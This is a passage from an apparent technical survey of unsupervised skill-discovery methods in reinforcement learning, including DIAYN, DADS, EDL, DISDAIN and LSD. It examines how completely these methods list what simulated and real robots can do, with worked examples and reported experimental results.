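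Adding more labels raises the ceiling of log N but doesn't ensure that the agent can use them. Strouse and colleagues cite earlier work that found methods like DIAYN struggled to learn large numbers of skills, and that proposed starting with a few and adding more during training. According to *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), a continuous z produces more skills than a long list of discrete labels. A continuous z isn't limited by log N, but the skills no longer form a numbered list.

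The designer can also choose which differences between skills count by showing the discriminator only part of the state. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest this, noting that the number of possible skills may grow exponentially with the number of quantities the agent observes. The ant observes 111. When the discriminator saw only the ant's center of mass, the skills became different ways of moving around, which helped the ant walk to a series of targets. An engineer who wanted to know everything the ant could do would have to choose what to show the discriminator before seeing any results.

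### Different lists can have the same score

Eysenbach and colleagues derived the two optimal skills for an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a simple grid. One skill wanders around the top half of the grid and the other around the bottom half. The skill can then be identified from the agent's cell, so H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information reaches its maximum of log 2. Having to stay within its half makes each skill's actions slightly less random, but this loss becomes negligible as the grid grows.

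"Diversity Is All You Need" calls an even partition of the states the "unique optimum" in its main text, but notes in the appendix proof that dividing the grid into left and right halves works just as well. The objective therefore doesn't determine the list of skills, although the paper doesn't draw this conclusion. One training run could produce "stay in the top half" and "stay in the bottom half", and another could produce "stay on the left" and "stay on the right". Both lists would get a perfect score without having any skills in common.

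The entropy term rules out some partitions because it favors short borders. DIAYN therefore favors cutting a long rectangle across the middle over cutting it lengthwise, and separating two rooms at the doorway. The term doesn't favor splitting a square into left and right halves over top and bottom halves, because the two borders are equally long.

The lists can also differ in how many states they cover. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of four skills in a maze. In one set, each skill stays in its own cell. In the other, each skill splits its time equally between two cells of its own. The mutual information is log 4 for both, even though the first set covers four cells and the second covers eight.

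It is less clear how much this matters on a robot. Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random numbers used in training made no noticeable difference to the skills. But for their 600 imitation tests, they took the recordings from a second training run so that none of the available skills would have produced them. Two runs may well find the same general kinds of behavior but differ in the individual skills.

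### Why unfamiliar states earn nothing

The discriminator learns only from states that the agent has visited. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) derives the resulting reward, assuming that the discriminator has learned everything it can from past experience. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, that skill earns the maximum reward, log N, which is 2.30 nats per step with ten skills. In a state that no skill has ever visited, the discriminator gives every skill equal probability, so the reward is zero. The agent is therefore rewarded for returning to familiar states but not for discovering new ones. The same result holds for methods that start from H(S). If the discriminator could assign an unfamiliar state to none of the skills, the penalty for going there would be unlimited.

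A real network usually makes some guess about places outside its training data. Campos and colleagues inspected a discriminator trained in a maze and found that it had divided up all of it, including the parts no skill had reached. This didn't help the agent explore, because each skill could earn the full reward as soon as it entered its own region.

In a maze of rooms with narrow openings, a simplified version of DIAYN learned ten skills, most of which stayed in different parts of the first room. Together they covered no more of the maze than an untrained network moving at random, so training had only sorted the agent's initial movements into ten groups. The skills also depended on where the agent started, for the same reason. In a straight corridor, the same agent learned completely different skills when it began at the left end than when it began in the middle.

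*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which even a perfect discriminator does not solve this problem. An agent has three actions. One of them, READ, would reveal an unknown fact about how its world works. Each of the other two leads to a different state that the agent can never leave. The agent has two skills, and each takes a different one of these two actions on the first step and then acts at random forever. The state identifies the skill perfectly and the actions are as random as possible, so both parts of DIAYN's objective are at their maximum, even though the agent never learns the fact that READ would reveal.

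### Exploring first

Campos and colleagues proposed separating exploration from skill learning. Their method, EDL, has three stages:

1. An exploration algorithm collects states from as much of the environment as possible.
2. A second network compresses these states into a small number of codes. Each code becomes a skill and stands for one region of the environment.
3. The policy learns to reach the region for each code, with the reward log q(s|z), where q(s|z) is the probability that the second network gives to state s under code z.

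In EDL, the reward no longer changes while the policy is learning, and a state can earn a high reward even if the policy has never been there. In a simple square maze where DIAYN-like methods never reached the right-hand side, EDL's ten skills spread over the whole area. In the corridor, EDL learned nearly the same skills from both starting points.

The exploration algorithm failed to get through the harder maze, which had narrow openings, so Campos and colleagues gave EDL states drawn evenly from the entire maze. Even then, the policy needed an extra technique to avoid getting stuck, because the reward measured straight-line distance and drew the agent toward walls. EDL eventually covered the maze, but only because the researchers had supplied the information that a complete inventory is meant to provide. Its skills can't go beyond the states collected in the first stage, whether an algorithm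 or a person collects them.

EDL also shows that the number of entries in the inventory can understate what a network can do. When Campos and colleagues blended the codes of two skills, the agent went to places between those skills' destinations. The ten codes were samples from a larger set of behaviors the policy could already perform.

### Rewarding disagreement

Strouse and colleagues kept exploration and skill learning together and changed the reward. DIAYN's reward is low when the discriminator's prediction is uncertain, which can happen for two reasons. Several skills may visit the same state, in which case the policy should change, or the discriminator may have too little data from that state, in which case the agent should return to collect more.

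Their method, DISDAIN, distinguishes the two by training several discriminators from different random starting points. They tend to disagree about unfamiliar states and to agree about familiar ones. The agent receives an extra reward equal to the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies:

r = H(average of qᵢ) − average of H(qᵢ).

Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a new state, one discriminator is certain that the first skill is running, and the other is certain that the second is. Their average prediction is 50–50, which has an entropy of one bit, while each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so the bonus is one bit. If both skills often visit the state, each discriminator will learn to predict 50–50. The average and the separate predictions then all have an entropy of one bit, so the bonus is zero.

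Strouse and colleagues tested this on a grid with four rooms, where the complete list of possible skills is known. The agent could reach 103 cells in its 20 steps and had 128 labels, so the log N ceiling did not limit how many skills it could learn. The discriminators judged only the final state, as in VIC. Without the bonus, the agent never learned more than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With it, the number of skills roughly tripled, and the best runs reached about 90 of the 103. In this small grid, a simple bonus for ending in rarely visited cells worked about as well.

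They also tested DISDAIN on 57 Atari games, with images as the agent's input and 64 labels. It increased the effective number of skills in 52 games, while a popular general-purpose exploration bonus helped in only 28, about what chance would give. Most of DISDAIN's gains were small. It added more than five skills in 18 games and more than ten in six. Nobody knows how many distinguishable behaviors these games allow, so the results don't show how close the longer lists of skills are to complete.

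### Coverage against distinctness

Another way to make an agent explore is to reward it for visiting varied states. In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) train a network to match changes of state with the skills that caused them, and reward the agent for producing changes that the network represents differently from one another. Complex environments support many skills and need a discriminator that can handle them, according to AIhub's explainer of the method, *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (2022). On a benchmark where agents first practice without a reward and then have a short time to learn a task, CIC did 1.79 times as well as earlier skill discovery methods.

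In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained several methods in the same maze, with ten skills and 250,000 steps each, and drew the resulting paths. DIAYN's skills were clearly distinct, but none reached the far corner, and neither did those of DADS, a method that predicts the effects of skills. CIC covered the maze best, but its skills were harder to tell apart because their paths were mixed together. Xiao and colleagues' own method, SD3, reached the farthest point from the start and kept its skills separate.

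SD3 estimates how often each skill visits each state, and rewards a skill for visiting states that the others do not. A parameter λ controls how strongly the objective separates the skills. When λ is 1, the objective equals the mutual information I(S;Z), and for larger values it exceeds I(S;Z) by at most log λ. A second reward encourages each skill to visit states that are new to it, even if other skills have visited them.

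The results are sensitive to the balance between the two rewards. With a weight of 0.02 on exploration, the skills were distinct but missed part of the maze. At 0.08 they explored enough, but runs of the same skill ended in scattered places. Xiao and colleagues chose 0.04. They could see which weight worked because they had a map of the maze, which an engineer examining an unfamiliar agent would not have.

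Le Tolguenec and colleagues give numbers for a similar comparison. They gave each skill-learning method six skills and counted the cells it reached during training, as a share of the most that any run reached. In their hardest maze, DIAYN reached 44 percent and their own method, LEADS, reached 91 percent. LEADS sends each skill toward states that the others rarely visit. A method that only sought novelty, without skills, reached 31 percent. DIAYN therefore explored better than its reward might suggest, but it reached fewer than half as many cells as LEADS. These figures include cells visited only early in training, so the final skills may cover less.

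More recent work relies less than DIAYN does on mutual information to find behaviors. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) has agents compete in games, which gives them a reason to learn moves such as punching, and uses mutual information to organize those moves into separate skills.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) put DIAYN's list to a practical test. They needed recordings of an agent steering around a block to a goal, and hoped that unsupervised skills would include some. They trained DIAYN with 64 labels, but none of the skills reached the goal, and with more training the discriminator began to overfit. They then switched to a related method that could favor states near a chosen target, and added a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for hitting the block. With only four skills,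 this method learned one that reached the goal. The agent was therefore capable of learning the behavior, even though it was missing from DIAYN's list of 64 skills.

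## DADS: skills with predictable effects

DIAYN's discriminator can identify the skill that best explains a recording, but it doesn't predict what a skill will do next. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (DADS), trained skills together with a model that predicts their effects. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, they did this because the effects of DIAYN's skills were so unpredictable that the skills were hard to chain together. DADS grew out of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. For a legged robot, predicting the result of every action in every state is very hard, but predicting one steady gait is much easier, so Sharma and colleagues looked for behaviors that are easy to predict.

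### From guessing the skill to predicting the next state

DADS maximizes what the skill reveals about the next state, s′, to someone who already knows the current state:

I(s′;z|s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s,z).

The first term is large when different skills lead from the same state to many different next states. The second is small when knowing the skill makes the next state easy to predict. DADS distinguishes skills by how they change the current state, rather than by which states they visit, as DIAYN does.

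DADS replaces the unknown true probability p(s′|s,z) with a network q(s′|s,z), called the skill-dynamics model. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws skills from the prior p(z) and runs each for an episode. For the simulated ant, one batch is 2,000 steps, or about ten skills.
2. The skill-dynamics model learns to give a higher probability to the next states that actually followed.
3. The updated model assigns a reward to every step in the batch.
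4. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm DIAYN also uses, adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

The reward compares the skill that was running with L skills drawn from the prior:

r = log [ q(s′|s,z) ÷ (1/L) Σᵢ q(s′|s,zᵢ) ].

L is 500 when z is continuous, and the sum runs over all the skills when they are discrete. Suppose the model gives the next state a probability of 0.8 under the skill that was running and an average of 0.1 under the sampled skills. The reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1) = ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. If the sampled skills also averaged 0.8, the reward would be zero, because any skill would probably have led to the same state. If the probability were 0.05 under the running skill and averaged 0.1 under the sampled skills, the reward would be −0.69 nats.

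### A score that can be too high

Unlike the average DIAYN reward, the average DADS reward can overestimate the mutual information, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Using q in the numerator still lowers the average, but the denominator also approximates a true probability, p(s′|s), and errors there raise it. The average can therefore be too high or too low, so its exponential is not a reliable lower bound on the number of distinguishable skills.

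*Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (Park and Levine, 2023) points out where the approximation fails. The denominator treats all skills as equally likely in every state. But if four skills walk in four different directions, only one of them reaches any given spot far along a path. Being there already identifies the skill, so the next state adds no information about the skill and the true value is zero. The reward can still be as high as ln 4, or 1.39 nats, because it depends on what the model predicts the other three skills would do from there.

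Sharma and colleagues defend the approximation for walking robots, whose skills should work anywhere. For an inventory, it is also useful to know what each skill would do from the same place, although the model may have no data on some skills there. Drawing a new skill at every step would improve the approximation, but when Sharma and colleagues tried this, the skills were no longer useful or interpretable. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2020), in *Reset-Free Lifelong Learning with Skill-Space Planning*, also found that the ant's skills were less varied when it switched often than when it kept each skill for a full 200-step episode.

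### What the simulated robots learned

Under DADS, the half-cheetah learned to run forward and backward with several gaits. It had learned to flip under DIAYN, but DADS discouraged flips because their landings are hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over. A simulated humanoid, which falls easily, learned to walk steadily in different directions.

For the ant, Sharma and colleagues compared 20 discrete skills with a continuous z made of two numbers between −1 and 1. The continuous version produced a much wider variety of paths, and the ant's direction of travel changed smoothly with z. This smoothness makes the infinite list of skills easier to read, because a map can show which direction the ant travels for each value of z.

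### The x-y prior

The ant's skills formed such a neat map partly because the skill-dynamics model predicted only the change in the ant's horizontal position, so the reward compared skills only by where they took the ant. This restriction is called the x-y prior and is unrelated to the skill prior p(z). Eysenbach and colleagues had restricted DIAYN's discriminator in the same way.

The restriction makes the skills more consistent. When Sharma and colleagues ran each skill several times, the paths varied much less under DADS than under DIAYN, even though both methods used the x-y prior. DADS without the prior fell in between.

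But the x-y prior also leaves out most of what an ant can do. If the ant gallops two meters north under one skill and drags itself there at the same speed under another, the model can't distinguish the two skills. Turning around, jumping on the spot and waving a leg all leave the x-y position unchanged, so together they can fill at most one entry in the inventory. Removing the prior isn't enough to add these behaviors. Park and colleagues argue that without it, methods based on mutual information tend to learn static skills.

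The same technique works for other parts of the state. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a simulated three-fingered hand next to a valve. The model predicted only the valve's angle, and the hand learned to turn the valve clockwise and counterclockwise. The researchers chose the angle so that the hand wouldn't just learn to move its fingers. The resulting list of skills covers only what the hand can do to the valve.

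### Planning with the forecasts

*DADS* (Sharma, 2020) chains the model's predictions to simulate a skill's whole path without running it. A planner can therefore use simulation to choose skills that suit a new task. To send the ant to a goal, the planner draws about 50 candidate values of z, simulates each for ten steps and scores the paths using the task's reward. It averages the candidates, giving much more weight to those with high scores, and draws new ones around the average. After ten rounds, the ant runs the chosen skill for ten steps and the planner starts again. If the reward comes only on arrival, the planner looks further ahead, with plans of four skills lasting 25 steps each.

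Sharma and colleagues tested this on goals up to 15 meters away along each axis, without further training. They measured the ant's average distance from the goal over 200 steps, as a fraction of its starting distance. They mainly compared DADS with PETS, a leading model-based method that predicts the results of single actions. They trained one version of PETS on random movements, one on trips to random goals and one on trips to the same goal used in the test. DADS did better than all three, and continuous skills did better than discrete ones. The x-y prior probably helped, since it built in the assumption that position would matter.

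A second comparison tested the skills themselves by training a separate network to choose a new skill every ten steps. The network could steer the ant to a goal with DADS skills but not with DIAYN skills, even though both sets used the x-y prior. With the DADS skills, it did about as well as the planner but needed 200,000 extra steps of practice for each goal.

Finally, they trained an ordinary reinforcement learner to reach any goal within 10 meters along each axis, and tested it on goals 5 to 30 meters away. Its performance dropped suddenly beyond its training range, while the planner's declined gradually. When the reward came only on arrival, the ordinary learner failed completely, but the planner did about as well as with a continuous reward for goals up to about 20 meters away.

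### What a forecast adds to an entry

An entry in the DADS inventory consists of a value of z and a prediction of what that skill does from a given state. With the x-y prior, the prediction is a direction and a distance, which is easy to understand and to check by running the skill. In tests on the ant, the prediction error grew more slowly than the distance the ant covered.

The forecast has two weaknesses as a description. It covers only the quantities the model predicts, so under the x-y prior it leaves out whether the ant will knock something over on the way. It also gives little indication of how reliable it is. The model expresses each prediction as a mixture of four bell curves of fixed width, so the curves can't widen for skills whose effects are less certain.

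Newer systems have made forecasts more useful and easier to read. *Dynamic Contrastive Skill Learning with State-Transition Based Skill Clustering* (2025) predicts the state a skill will lead to and keeps the skill running until the agent gets there or runs out of time. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) generates a robot's movements together with a list of symbolic facts that should become true as it moves. A monitor can compare those facts with what happens, and a standard planner can use them to combine skills. However, this system learns from demonstrations that people have sorted by skill, so it describes abilities they had already chosen.

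### Twenty hours on a real robot

The 2020 follow-up also trained DADS on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints. The original algorithm discarded its data after each update and needed 16 million steps to train the simulated ant with the x-y prior. Sharma and colleagues changed it to reuse older data, giving more weight to actions that the current policy is likely to take. This cut the data needed by up to a factor of four.

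D'Kitty's policy received 43 numbers describing the robot, but the skill-dynamics model covered only its horizontal position. Training took 20 hours spread over three days, or about 300,000 steps. In the first hour, the robot learned to stay upright. After five or six hours it had a regular gait but moved in fairly random directions, and by 16 hours it could move reliably in several directions. In 20 trials with randomly chosen skills, it covered an average of 2.17 meters in ten seconds and fell once. The planner could also steer it to a goal without further training.

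The setup influenced which skills the robot learned. An episode ended whenever the robot tilted more than 25 degrees, so rolling over or lying on its side could not become skills. The cables pulled on the robot, which encouraged simple movements and more than one gait. The walled area started at four meters square and was too small even after the researchers enlarged it. They shortened the episodes from 200 steps to 60 to keep the robot inside, but this began to harm learning, so they stopped training while the reward was still rising. They expected that longer training would have produced more skills. People also had to reset the robot, tighten its screws and sometimes replace its motors.

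### Erratic behavior drops off the list

DADS discourages flips, which is an advantage for navigation. But someone checking whether a robot is safe needs to know about flips, because a robot that can throw itself onto its back may be more dangerous than one that can only walk. An inventory from DADS is likely to leave out such behavior.

The mutual information formula alone doesn't require skills to be predictable. Suppose one of 20 skills is a flip with ten equally likely landings that no other skill produces. A perfect model gives the actual landing a probability of 0.1 under the flip and zero under the other 19 skills, for an average of 0.005 across all 20. The ratio is 20, the same as for a completely predictable skill. Erratic skills lose reward when their outcomes overlap with those of other skills, or when the model can't represent their outcomes. A model that can't predict where the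 flip will land gives the landing about the same low probability under every skill, so the reward is close to zero.

The second cause matters because real models are limited. The standard simulated ant is deterministic, but Park and Levine found that networks still predicted its movements poorly when it acted at random. Widening the layers from 256 units to 2,048 didn't eliminate the errors. A behavior that has the same result every time can therefore be missing from the inventory because the forecasting network was too weak.

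Park and Levine built a related method, PMA, which removes actions with unpredictable results and plans with those that remain. They call this a lossy procedure and prove a limit on how much it can distort the estimated score of a policy. The limit grows with the model's remaining errors and with how poorly the permitted actions can reproduce the policy's effects. Removing actions therefore helps when it makes prediction much more accurate and good behavior rarely requires the removed actions. Their example is driving, which doesn't require a model of the many ways to break a car, though a safety inspector would want those ways included in an inventory.

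They also compared PMA with DADS on simulated robots. When they trained a controller entirely inside each learned model, the DADS model predicted a score close to the one the controller achieved in the simulator. But that score was far below PMA's, because DADS had covered too few states and actions.

PMA explores more than DADS because it adds a reward for states where several models disagree, much as DISDAIN does. DADS has no such reward, and Campos and colleagues found that a simplified version of it explored no better than DIAYN in the maze where DIAYN's skills mostly stayed in the first room. Some recent methods don't reward predictability. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026), for instance, rewards each skill for moving as far as possible in its own direction through a learned representation of the states.

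### Behavior that no single entry lists

The ant can follow a series of checkpoints by switching between skills, although no single skill takes it through them all. Even a complete list of an agent's skills can therefore leave out much of what the agent can do by combining them. With 20 skills, for example, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million different sequences of five.

Many of these sequences have the same result. If each skill moves the ant by a fixed amount in open space, the order doesn't affect where it ends up, which leaves 42,504 combinations. But order matters when there are walls or movable objects, since walking to a box and then pushing north has a different result from doing the same things in the reverse order. With a continuous z, the number of sequences is infinite.

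Lu and colleagues show how much combining skills can help. They used an extension of DADS to train a one-legged hopper on recorded data from a forward-hopping task, then tested it on hopping at different speeds and in both directions. Their planner chose among skills and looked 180 steps ahead. For comparison, they planned over single actions, looking 180 or 25 steps ahead. The table gives normalized scores, where higher is better.

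| Task | Skills, 180 steps | Actions, 180 steps | Actions, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, fast | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Forward, slow | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Backward, slow | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Planning over skills worked even for hopping backward, although the data came from a different task. Lu and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to the skills keeping the hopper to behavior that the model predicted more accurately. Random actions occasionally led to very large prediction errors, and a planner can choose an action because such an error makes its result look good.

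An auditor could use the same kind of planner to search for dangerous sequences without running them on a robot. The search would miss any that depend on effects the model doesn't predict, such as a collision under the x-y prior. The auditor would also have to specify the danger as a reward, which requires thinking of it first, as with a hand-written test.

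## Static postures in a simulated ant, and the Lipschitz remedy

When DADS taught the simulated ant to walk, its model covered only the ant's horizontal position. In 2022, Park and colleagues gave DADS, DIAYN and several related methods the ant's full state instead. When z was two real numbers, DIAYN and DADS taught the ant to hold different postures, and it barely left its starting point. Using five numbers didn't help. Park and colleagues call such skills static because in each one the ant only holds a distinctive pose or makes a tiny change.

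Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Braxlines*, had already seen this failure with a different simulator and learning algorithm. Their ant learned eight DIAYN skills that were only slightly different poses. They estimated the mutual information between the skill and the ant's horizontal velocity at 0.034 when the discriminator saw the full state and 1.115 when it saw only the velocity. In either bits or nats, 0.034 corresponds to barely more than one effective skill, so an observer who knew only the ant's horizontal velocity could hardly tell the eight skills apart.

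DIAYN and DADS also fail this way when z is discrete. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained both with 16 numbered skills and again got only poses. Other methods fail similarly. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, tested ASE and CASSI on a simulation of the four-legged robot ANYmal. When the methods used the full state, the skills differed mostly in joint positions.

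Eysenbach and colleagues' ant learned to jump and flip, so DIAYN doesn't always produce static poses. Its objective allows jumping and flipping but doesn't reward them more than posing.

### Why small differences score as well as large ones

Mutual information stays the same when someone changes the scale of the states. If an engineer divides every number in the state by 1,000, a discriminator can multiply it by 1,000 again and identify the skill as well as before. More generally,

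I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z)

for any smooth function f that can be undone. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, prove this, and *Beyond Normal* (2023) proves it for any continuous function that never maps two states to the same value. The reason is that mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio p(s,z) ÷ [p(s)p(z)]. Stretching the states changes p(s,z) and p(s) by the same factor, which cancels.

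Suppose an ant has 16 equally likely skills, each of which bends one knee to a different angle, with the angles two degrees apart. A second ant has 16 equally likely skills, each of which walks in a different direction. If a discriminator can always identify the skill from the final state, H(Z|S) is zero for both ants, and the mutual information is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Both ants therefore have 16 effective skills, although the first ant stays in place.

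DIAYN scores every state, so it may even score the poses higher than walks. An ant can bend its knee within a few steps, but 16 walks that start from the same place may look alike at first. If the first 20 steps of a 200-step episode revealed nothing about the skill and the rest identified it exactly, the walks would average 3.6 bits out of a possible 4.

Poses are also easier to learn. Walking requires the ant to coordinate four legs without falling over, while a pose requires only a few joint angles. Park and colleagues point out that the discriminator can infer z directly from those angles. According to Gu and colleagues, actions affect some parts of the state more than others, and the agent often learns to vary the easiest part first.

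The x-y prior changes which differences count, but doesn't require them to be large. When Atanassov and colleagues restricted CASSI to the robot's position, its six skills moved the robot to different places, but each covered less than a meter. The objective rewards reaching six nearby spots as much as six distant ones, as long as a discriminator can tell them apart.

*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes a similar problem, in which a policy could signal its skill by whether it lifted part of a robot 9 or 10 centimeters. In one example, every skill appeared to turn the robot clockwise. The paper adds noise to the discriminator's input so that the discriminator can't detect such small differences. The noise sets a minimum size for a useful difference but gives the agent little reason to exceed it by much. *SCALAR* (2026) still lists such trivial differences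 as a weakness of discriminator-based methods.

### Deriving LSD from the VIC bound

Park and colleagues' solution, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), starts from VIC's variational bound, which scores a skill by its first and last states. They introduce a network φ that maps each state to a point in a latent space with as many dimensions as z. The change φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) over an episode then serves as the discriminator's guess of z. If the discriminator's uncertainty follows a bell curve of fixed width, the bound is, apart from a constant,

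−½ E‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖².

Expanding the square gives

E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z] − ½ E‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² + constant.

The first term is large when the latent change points in the direction of z. The second penalizes long latent changes, so the agent gains nothing from moving further once that change matches z. LSD keeps the first term and drops the second. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues later argued in *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) that methods based on mutual information can also work well if their reward drops a comparable term.

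Without the penalty, φ could increase the score without limit by assigning huge latent distances to tiny movements. LSD therefore requires that latent distances never exceed state distances:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

This is a Lipschitz constraint, a limit on how much a function can stretch distances. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* explained in 2019 why such a limit helps. An unrestricted network can exaggerate one small difference between samples until that difference alone satisfies the objective. With the limit, the network has to find more or larger differences.

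Suppose z has length 1, a pose changes the ant's state by 0.5 units, and a walk changes it by 20. The pose can earn at most 0.5 in an episode, and the walk up to 20. LSD makes the differences between skills larger, but its score is a distance multiplied by the length of z, so taking the exponential no longer gives an effective number of skills, as it does in VIC.

The total change over an episode is the sum of the changes at each step, so LSD can give the agent a reward at every step:

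r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

If z = (1, 0) and one step changes the latent position by (0.3, 0.1), the reward is 0.3. Undoing the step earns −0.3, so swaying back and forth earns nothing overall. Once the ant has adopted a pose, holding it earns nothing either. But in DIAYN with 16 skills, a perfectly recognizable pose earns ln 16, or 2.77 nats, at every step.

Training alternates between improving the policy with soft actor-critic and improving φ on the same objective. Park and colleagues enforce the constraint with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer of the network can stretch its input. When they removed the constraint, the alignment form of the reward, or the difference between latent positions from LSD, the area the ant covered fell sharply. Adding spectral normalization to DIAYN did not produce large movements, because its objective still did not reward larger latent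 distances.

A latent direction also makes it easier to find a skill for a given purpose. To move from state s toward a goal g, the agent chooses a z that points from φ(s) to φ(g), and updates z as it moves. Park and colleagues tested this on a point moving around a plane, trained in episodes of only ten steps. LSD reached 92 percent of goals placed up to 80 units away along each axis, while two versions of DIAYN reached 5 and 15 percent.

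### Why numbered skills need zero-centered labels

Discrete methods often represent skill k as a one-hot label, a list with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. With these labels, LSD's skills could all collapse into a single behavior.

Suppose 16 skills all send the ant to the same state, 20 units from its start. The network φ can represent this move as an increase of 5 in each of its 16 dimensions. The length of that change is √(16 × 5²) = 20, which equals the distance moved and so satisfies the constraint. Each skill's one-hot label selects one of these increases as its reward, so every skill earns 5. Skills that reached separate distant states could earn more, but the agent needs to find only one distant state to earn this much.

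The cause is that the average one-hot label is not zero. In the direction of that average, a single movement can earn a reward for all skills at once. LSD instead uses labels with a 1 in the skill's own position and −1/(N−1) in the others. With 16 skills, each label has one 1 and fifteen entries of −1/15, so the reward for the same trip is

5 − (1/15)(15 × 5) = 0.

If all 16 skills make the same movement, their rewards add up to zero wherever they end up, because their labels add up to zero. The skills must therefore end in different places to earn a positive average reward. Continuous LSD doesn't reward a shared destination on average either, because it draws z from a normal distribution centered on zero.

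### Comparison with earlier methods

Park and colleagues compared continuous LSD with six earlier methods, including DIAYN, DADS and EDL, on the ant and a simulated humanoid. They trained each method eight times. For each run, they sampled 200 trajectories and counted the squares of a horizontal grid that the robot visited. On both robots, LSD covered more squares than any other method, including versions that used the x-y prior or similar help.

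The result is strong evidence that LSD learns to travel even when no one specifies which variables describe position. It is weaker evidence that the learned skills are varied, because this measure counts only horizontal position.

In an appendix, Park and colleagues test the claim about static skills more directly by measuring the distance between the robot's first and last states, with all the state variables put on a common scale. For both the half-cheetah and the ant, DIAYN and DADS produced smaller changes than a policy that acted at random. This measure would miss a robot that ran in a circle, but that is unlikely to explain the result, since the ant's recorded paths also stayed close to the start.

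In another test, more training made the problem worse. Park and colleagues gave the half-cheetah eight numbered skills, then trained a controller to choose among them to jump hurdles. The controller did worse with DIAYN and DADS skills from 2 million training episodes than with skills from 500,000, but with LSD it did better after the longer training. They explain that DIAYN and DADS gradually replace jumping and moving with poses, whose results are easier to predict. Training one of these methods for longer therefore doesn't necessarily produce a more complete inventory.

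### Sixteen skills for the ant

Discrete LSD learned a more varied set of skills than the continuous version. Park and colleagues describe one set of 16 for the ant:

| Type of skill | Number |
|---|---|
| Locomotion | 5 |
| Rotation | 6 |
| Posing | 3 |
| Flipping | 2 |

The reported skills were similarly varied on other robots. The half-cheetah ran in several postures, rolled in both directions and held poses. The humanoid moved in different directions with different gaits and speeds.

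People sorted the skills into these types by watching them. Park and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each label and each state variable. Two of the rotation skills, for example, correlated strongly with the ant's orientation. Such correlations can help people decide where to look, but someone still has to decide that the movement is a rotation and that six rotations belong together.

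The LSD set makes a much better inventory than 16 poses, although both could have a mutual information of 4 bits. A person reading the list of poses would probably write a single entry, "stands in slightly different ways", but could write at least four for the LSD set. Whether they should write four or 16 depends on the purpose. Someone planning a route needs to distinguish the five locomotion skills, while someone checking whether the ant can end up on its back may only need to know that it can flip.

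Mutual information isn't enough to make that choice, because skills can be distinguishable without differing in ways that matter. LSD also requires the differences to be large, which rules out many trivial ones, but size is an imperfect guide to importance. A gripper that closes by one more centimeter may hold a cup instead of dropping it, yet that change could be much smaller in state space than waving the empty arm.

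Three of the 16 skills still hold poses, so LSD reduces the number of static skills but doesn't eliminate them. The breakdown comes from a single set of skills, and Park and colleagues don't report how much it varied between training runs.

### Which distance to use

Unlike mutual information, LSD depends on units. If the ant's position is recorded in centimeters instead of meters, the same walk becomes 100 times as long, while a change in a joint angle stays the same. To reduce this effect, Park and colleagues rescaled each state variable using its average and spread over 10,000 episodes of random actions. They acknowledge that the skills still depend on the shape of the region the robot can reach after this rescaling.

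They also expect LSD to have trouble with camera images, where the distance between two states may mean little. Turning on a lamp can change almost every pixel, while a small but important object may occupy only a few.

A third limit is that every skill in continuous LSD moves the robot as far as possible, because the direction of z selects a direction of movement but the length of z has no effect. Park and colleagues found that the ant's skills remained mostly locomotion even when z had three, four or five dimensions. Some values of z then produced walks in the same direction, which would be duplicates in an inventory.

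Atanassov and colleagues found that LSD also leaves out slow movement. When they trained it on the simulated ANYmal and sampled 1,000 trajectories, almost all were fast. When they used the skills to send the robot to a target, it repeatedly overshot. Their own method keeps the Lipschitz constraint but restores the penalty that LSD drops, so that the length of the latent change must match that of z. The resulting skills covered a wide range of speeds, and a real ANYmal could walk to a target and stop there. The constraint alone doesn't guarantee slow skills, because a small latent change can still correspond to a large real one. They relied on additional rewards, such as one for saving energy, to discourage unnecessary movement.

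The choice of distance matters even more when a robot can handle objects. In the original LSD experiments, a robot arm learned to move an object around a table, but φ received only the object's state. In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues removed this restriction and found that LSD mainly varied the arm's position and ignored the object. Moving the arm already produced a large distance in state space, without any need to learn to push the object. Rescaling the state variables in two different ways did not solve the problem.

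They then compared methods in a simulated kitchen with 13 known tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. Each method learned 16 numbered skills, and a task counted as discovered if at least one of 50 sampled trajectories completed it. On average, DIAYN discovered four tasks and DADS none. LSD discovered only two, although it had covered the most ground with the ant.

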